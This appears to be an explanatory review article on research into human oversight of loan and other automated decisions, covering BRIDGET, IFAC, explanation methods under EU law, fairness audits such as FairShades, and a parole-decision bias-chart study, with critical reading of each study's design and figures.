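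To discourage over-reliance, BRIDGET also sends the officer a random share of the confident cases, about 30% with a belief threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would send the officer more low-belief cases but cut the random checks to 10% of the rest, which a cautious bank might not want.

If the model's performance drops too far, or it hands decisions back to the officer too often, BRIDGET alerts the officer, who can take charge again. Such a decline could mean that new applicants no longer resemble the ones the model learned from.

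While the officer is in command, they commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which should protect their independent judgement. In the machine's phase, however, the officer can read an explanation of the model's prediction before making a random check. An explanation that makes people more likely to agree, as in the car experiment, would weaken this check, which is meant to catch over-reliance.

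BRIDGET also doesn't measure whether the loan decisions were good. It treats the officer's final answer as the truth, so a model gets an excellent record by agreeing with the officer. If the officer wrongly refuses self-employed applicants, the model will learn to do the same and may be allowed to take over. Mazzoni and colleagues assume that the expert is reliable, and the design makes most sense when that is true.

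They left testing to future work, and the abstract of the later published version, *Bridging the gap in hybrid decision-making systems* (2025), reports no results. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Alessio Malizia tested an earlier system, described in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* (2024), with simulated users. Simulations can show whether the system works under different patterns of behaviour, but the programmer has to decide in advance how people will respond to a suggestion or an explanation.

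### Passing on decisions that look unfair

BRIDGET's model abstains when its prediction is uncertain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, a classifier built by Guidotti's colleagues that also abstains on some high-confidence predictions. Guidotti is not an author of the paper. FAIR and other grants funded its Pisa researchers.

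IFAC first checks whether a person belongs to a group that the underlying model tends to treat badly, such as black women in their thirties working in management. If so, it compares the prediction with the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group. A large gap marks the prediction as possibly unfair. IFAC then acts as follows:

| | Model is confident | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
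| Prediction looks fair | Keep it | Pass to a person |
| Prediction looks unfair | Pass to a person | Reverse it automatically |

Automatic reversal is hard to reconcile with human control, since nobody reviews the new decision. Lenders and colleagues regard it as safe because an unfair and uncertain prediction is probably wrong. In their main tests, they set IFAC to pass on every suspect prediction for human review if possible, and to reverse predictions only when there were too many to pass on.

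The explanations give reviewers a comparison they can check for fairness. In one example, the model predicted low incomes for two black women in management, while many of the most similar white men earned high incomes. Many of those men had more education and worked longer hours than one of the women, so a reviewer might keep the model's prediction for her. The other woman matched the men on both points, which gave the reviewer grounds to override the model. Unlike the explanations in the car experiment, these give reviewers reasons to doubt the model.

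On the income data, one type of model classified 78% of people correctly when it had to decide every case. When it could abstain on about a fifth of cases, based on uncertainty alone, it classified 83% of the rest correctly, compared with 80% for IFAC. But the rate at which it missed people with high incomes then differed by 0.4 between white men and black women. With IFAC, the largest gap between groups was 0.2.

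These accuracy figures leave out the cases that went to a person. Out of 100 cases, the model alone gets 78 right. IFAC gets about 64 right among the 80 it decides, so a reviewer would need to get 14 of the other 20 right to match the model. If the system abstained based only on uncertainty, about 12 would be enough. Lenders and colleagues did not test whether reviewers can do this, with or without the explanations, and they suggest user studies as a next step.

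## Accountability and fairness audits

Accountability matters after a loan decision, when an applicant, a court or a regulator asks the bank to justify it. In the MIMOSA framework paper, Guidotti and colleagues argue that interpretability lets people scrutinise a model's decisions, which is essential for finding errors and bias and for holding AI systems accountable.

The argument works best for errors. If the bank refused an applicant because of income it had recorded wrongly, seeing the rule lets the applicant point out the mistake. Bias is harder to spot, because one refusal seldom reveals how the bank treats other people. A model also can't be held accountable for its decisions, so someone must have the legal power to make the bank answer for them.

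### Explanations under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where it allows them, people can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in the regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, so lawyers dispute its force. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) hold in *The explanation dialogues* that people must understand a decision at least partly to contest it.

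In this study, which FAIR partly funded, the researchers asked legal experts to judge explanations of loan refusals. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews. For the study, the experts acted as a bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank's model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and was about 82% accurate on German credit data.

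Each expert considered two customers who had been refused a loan, one the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had rated wrongly. Every expert saw a global SHAP chart of the features that mattered most across all customers, plus two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a pair of LORE rules, or DiCE examples of similar customers who would have got the loan.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
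|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Opinions varied |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They disagreed most about LORE, whose rules one expert called "fairly intelligible" and another considered too difficult for an ordinary bank customer. One expert who judged DiCE found it hard to imagine how an individual could productively assess the risk of discrimination at all.

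Four opinions on LORE are too few to rank it against the other methods. The overall result is unlikely to reflect hostility to this kind of research, since Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, who co-wrote the study, had worked on LORE with Guidotti. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank gave truthful explanations, which a real applicant cannot check.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that score people's credit. Providers must document how a system works and give instructions that make human oversight possible. Organisations that use such a system to help make decisions must give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and the main elements of the decision.

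In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten post-hoc methods against these duties. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, and gave more weight to those the Act makes mandatory. SHAP came first for every duty. It scored 0.80 out of 1 for explanations to affected people, the average of 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity. LORE was not among the ten, but surrogate decision trees, from which it draws its rules, got the lowest possible rating for stability.

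These scores are weak evidence about how the methods behave. The researchers based them on published literature, had ChatGPT draft them and then revised every one. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. They gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability and LIME 1, but Piaggesi and colleagues had found LIME's explanations far more stable than SHAP's between similar cases. The legal experts also found SHAP's charts confusing, so a bank that chose SHAP because of this ranking might still give its customers explanations they couldn't use.

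### Measuring a gap between groups

A fairness audit has to look beyond single decisions. One of the measures that Guidotti and colleagues set out, statistical disparity, compares how often a model favours people in a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, with how often it favours everyone else:

SD = P(approved | protected group) − P(approved | everyone else)

A value of 0 means that the approval rates are equal. Suppose the bank receives 100 applications from each group, with these results:

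| | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 16 of 20 approved | 48 of 60 approved |
| Lower income | 24 of 80 approved | 12 of 40 approved |
| Total | 40 of 100 approved | 60 of 100 approved |

The statistical disparity is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Guidotti and colleagues also define a conditional version of the measure, which compares people who are alike in some relevant respect. The bank approves 80% of higher-income applicants and 30% of lower-income applicants in each group, so the disparity conditional on income is 0.

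Whether the bank has discriminated therefore depends on whether income is a legitimate reason for the difference, which the formula can't determine. A bank would say that income is legitimate because it affects repayment. A critic might reply that the protected group earns less because of discrimination elsewhere, and that the model passes this on.

Knowing what causes what would help auditors, who most need to find the causal links between sensitive attributes and decisions. Guidotti, Martina Cinquini and others tested algorithms that try to infer causes from data, using artificial datasets to which they had added known amounts of bias. According to the abstract on the website of the MIMOSA project (*Mining Interpretable Models explOiting Sophisticated Algorithms*, 2024), even moderate bias could make the algorithms miss causal links, especially those between sensitive attributes and decisions.

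In the framework paper, a model passes a fairness check if its disparity is no greater than a threshold fixed in advance by whoever runs the check. An auditor should use the absolute value of the disparity, because a disparity of −0.20 would otherwise pass any positive threshold.

Other measures take account of whether the model was right. "Equal opportunity", for example, compares approval rates only among people who would repay their loans. Refusing people who would default therefore doesn't count against the bank, but the bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

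### An early audit with FairShades

Guidotti combined explanations with fairness tests before FAIR began. In *FairShades*, Marchiori Manerba and Guidotti (2021) audited software that detects abusive language. Such software can flag a harmless mention of a minority as abuse, partly because the abusive posts it learns from often mention minorities.

FairShades treats the detector as a black box, so an auditor needs only its outputs. It uses a testing framework called CheckList to generate counterfactual sentences, so "My neighbour is a Christian" might become "My neighbour is a Muslim". Both sentences are harmless, so if the detector flags only the second, it has reacted to the religion.

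One such pair could be a fluke, so an auditor has to combine the results of many pairs. Suppose a detector flags 4 of 200 harmless sentences about Christians (2%), but 30 (15%) when the same sentences mention Muslims instead. The gap is 13 percentage points. Repeating the comparison for women, gay people and immigrants would show which group the detector treats worst. FairShades likewise aims to identify the sensitive categories a detector discriminates against most.

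Marchiori Manerba and Guidotti tested FairShades on detectors built from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and presented the results as evidence that it could reveal biases. In *Fine-Grained Fairness Analysis of Abusive Language Detection Systems with CheckList*, Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli examined two BERT-based detectors, one trained on general hate speech and the other on misogyny. They found that such models were highly accurate but not correspondingly fair.

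FairShades comes from an earlier stage of both the technology and Guidotti's funding. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists it under the European Research Council's XAI grant on the page *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*. The same page lists *Social Bias Probing*, a 2024 paper in which Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and two colleagues moved on to testing language models themselves.

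A newer method, RaMiCo, could serve a similar purpose for other kinds of data. Guidotti and three colleagues designed it to change one feature at a time in cases from many parts of a dataset, and to turn the results into counterfactual rules for the whole model. If a rule showed that changing only the applicant's sex reversed a decision, an auditor would have a clear lead. The RaMiCo abstract on the MIMOSA website says such rules can reduce the risk of hidden biases, but mentions no fairness audit.

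### How an explanation can hide discrimination

Running altered sentences through a detector shows how the detector itself behaves, whereas a surrogate can leave out the feature that matters. In the earlier example of a bank that refuses everyone from certain postcodes, the surrogate tree used only income. Guidotti and colleagues give neighbourhood as the classic proxy for nationality, since people of the same nationality often live near each other. An auditor who relied on that tree could therefore miss discrimination by nationality.

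In the 2023 doctoral proposal *Fairness Auditing, Explanation and Debiasing in Linguistic Data and Language Models*, Marchiori Manerba warned that people might use unreliable explanations to certify "shallow fairness", and criticised audits that only check whether a model uses sensitive attributes. A bank can delete nationality from its data and still discriminate by postcode, and the deletion makes the discrimination harder to find.

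Work by Marchiori Manerba and Morini supports the warning. They found that explanation techniques alone could not effectively uncover bias against a racial dialect in a dataset of abusive language. The doctoral proposal is therefore to combine explanations with a comparison of the model's errors across groups, and to repeat the checks over time.

The MIMOSA framework partly answers the objection. It measures fairness from the model's decisions, so a misleading explanation can't improve the score. Guidotti and colleagues describe auditing as a cycle of testing, correcting and retesting the model. They would also replace the black box with a readable model, which removes the risk that a surrogate misrepresents the black box.

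Proxies remain a problem even when a model's rules are visible. If a decision tree shows that people from certain postcodes are refused, the auditor still has to find out who lives there.

### Building fairness into the model

Guidotti and colleagues consider fairness constraints built into a model from the start more reliable than corrections made after it is finished. They also want MIMOSA's models to protect privacy, though privacy and fairness can conflict.

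Anonymisation can hide the patterns that reveal bias. If the bank protects its customers by merging several small nationalities into "other", nobody can check how it treats each one. Explanations can also leak personal data. The paper cites research showing that explanations can help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and that surrogates carry similar risks.

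Guidotti and colleagues conclude that designers can't always maximise interpretability, fairness and privacy together. They cite a proposal to fix the required level of privacy first and then set a minimum for fairness. They also cite more encouraging work, in which readable models gave strong privacy guarantees without losing much performance.

SafeGen, a 2025 method by Cinquini, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and two colleagues, addresses fairness and privacy before a model is trained. It replaces the original data with synthetic records using a genetic algorithm, the type of search LORE uses to create artificial applicants. According to the abstract on MIMOSA's website, SafeGen consistently achieved strong anonymisation on several benchmarks while "preserving or improving dataset fairness", and handling both aims together worked significantly better than handling them separately.

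"Preserving" fairness may mean leaving an unfair dataset as unfair as before. Fairer data also do not guarantee fairer decisions, so a bank that trained its model on SafeGen's records would still need to audit the model.

A bank may also be able to reduce unfairness without losing accuracy. Researchers have often found that very different models perform about equally well on the same data, which they call the Rashomon effect. Suppose two decision trees are each right about 80% of the time, but one has a disparity of −0.20 and the other −0.05. The bank could choose the second. This strengthens the case for accountability, because a bank that kept the first tree could no longer defend the larger disparity as necessary for accuracy.

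MIMOSA is meant to search large sets of such models for ones that are accurate, readable and fair. Existing methods can already list every good decision tree of a limited size, but Guidotti and colleagues have not yet shown how well the search scales when it must satisfy several ethical constraints at once. They also leave extensive testing on real data to future work.

Choosing a fair model by its explanations would be risky, and measured outcomes are a safer basis. The paper describes four models with almost identical performance and very different explanations, so a bank could pick the one whose explanations look fairest. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, found that explanations could identify biased predictions, even in models trained to rely less on sensitive features, but were less reliable for choosing fair models. That study concerned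 text, so the result may not hold for small decision trees.

### Warning decision-makers about bias

A bank that has to keep a biased model could at least show its staff the results of an audit. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 American non-experts to decide whether to release candidates whose profiles were adapted from the COMPAS data. Half the participants were black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women.

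Each participant worked in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

The researchers used no real model. They set the recommendations to be right half the time and generated the charts from random numbers, so neither helped participants identify who would reoffend. They judged fairness by the gap between each participant's results for black and white candidates, and between those for men and women.

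| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race (percentage points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average accuracy gap by sex (percentage points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts significantly reduced bias compared with unaided decisions, and improved fairness only marginally compared with AI advice alone. But the number of decisions doubled from one condition to the next, which could explain the smaller gaps.

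A participant who judges four black and four white candidates will often do better on one group by luck. Someone with a 60% chance of being right about each candidate of either race would show an average gap of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. The gaps in the experiment were no larger than these. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but the close match with chance makes the claimed effect doubtful.

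They also reported that the average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when participants worked alone to 63% with the charts. This may be another effect of small samples. Half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all refusals must have been correct in every condition. The average could be 45% only because participants who refused very few people counted as much as those who refused many.

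The charts' content was random, so even if they did change behaviour, the experiment could not show whether accurate information about bias helps. A warning might simply make people more careful. After watching a video on how to read the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. A better test would give every condition the same number of decisions and use charts from an audit of a real model.
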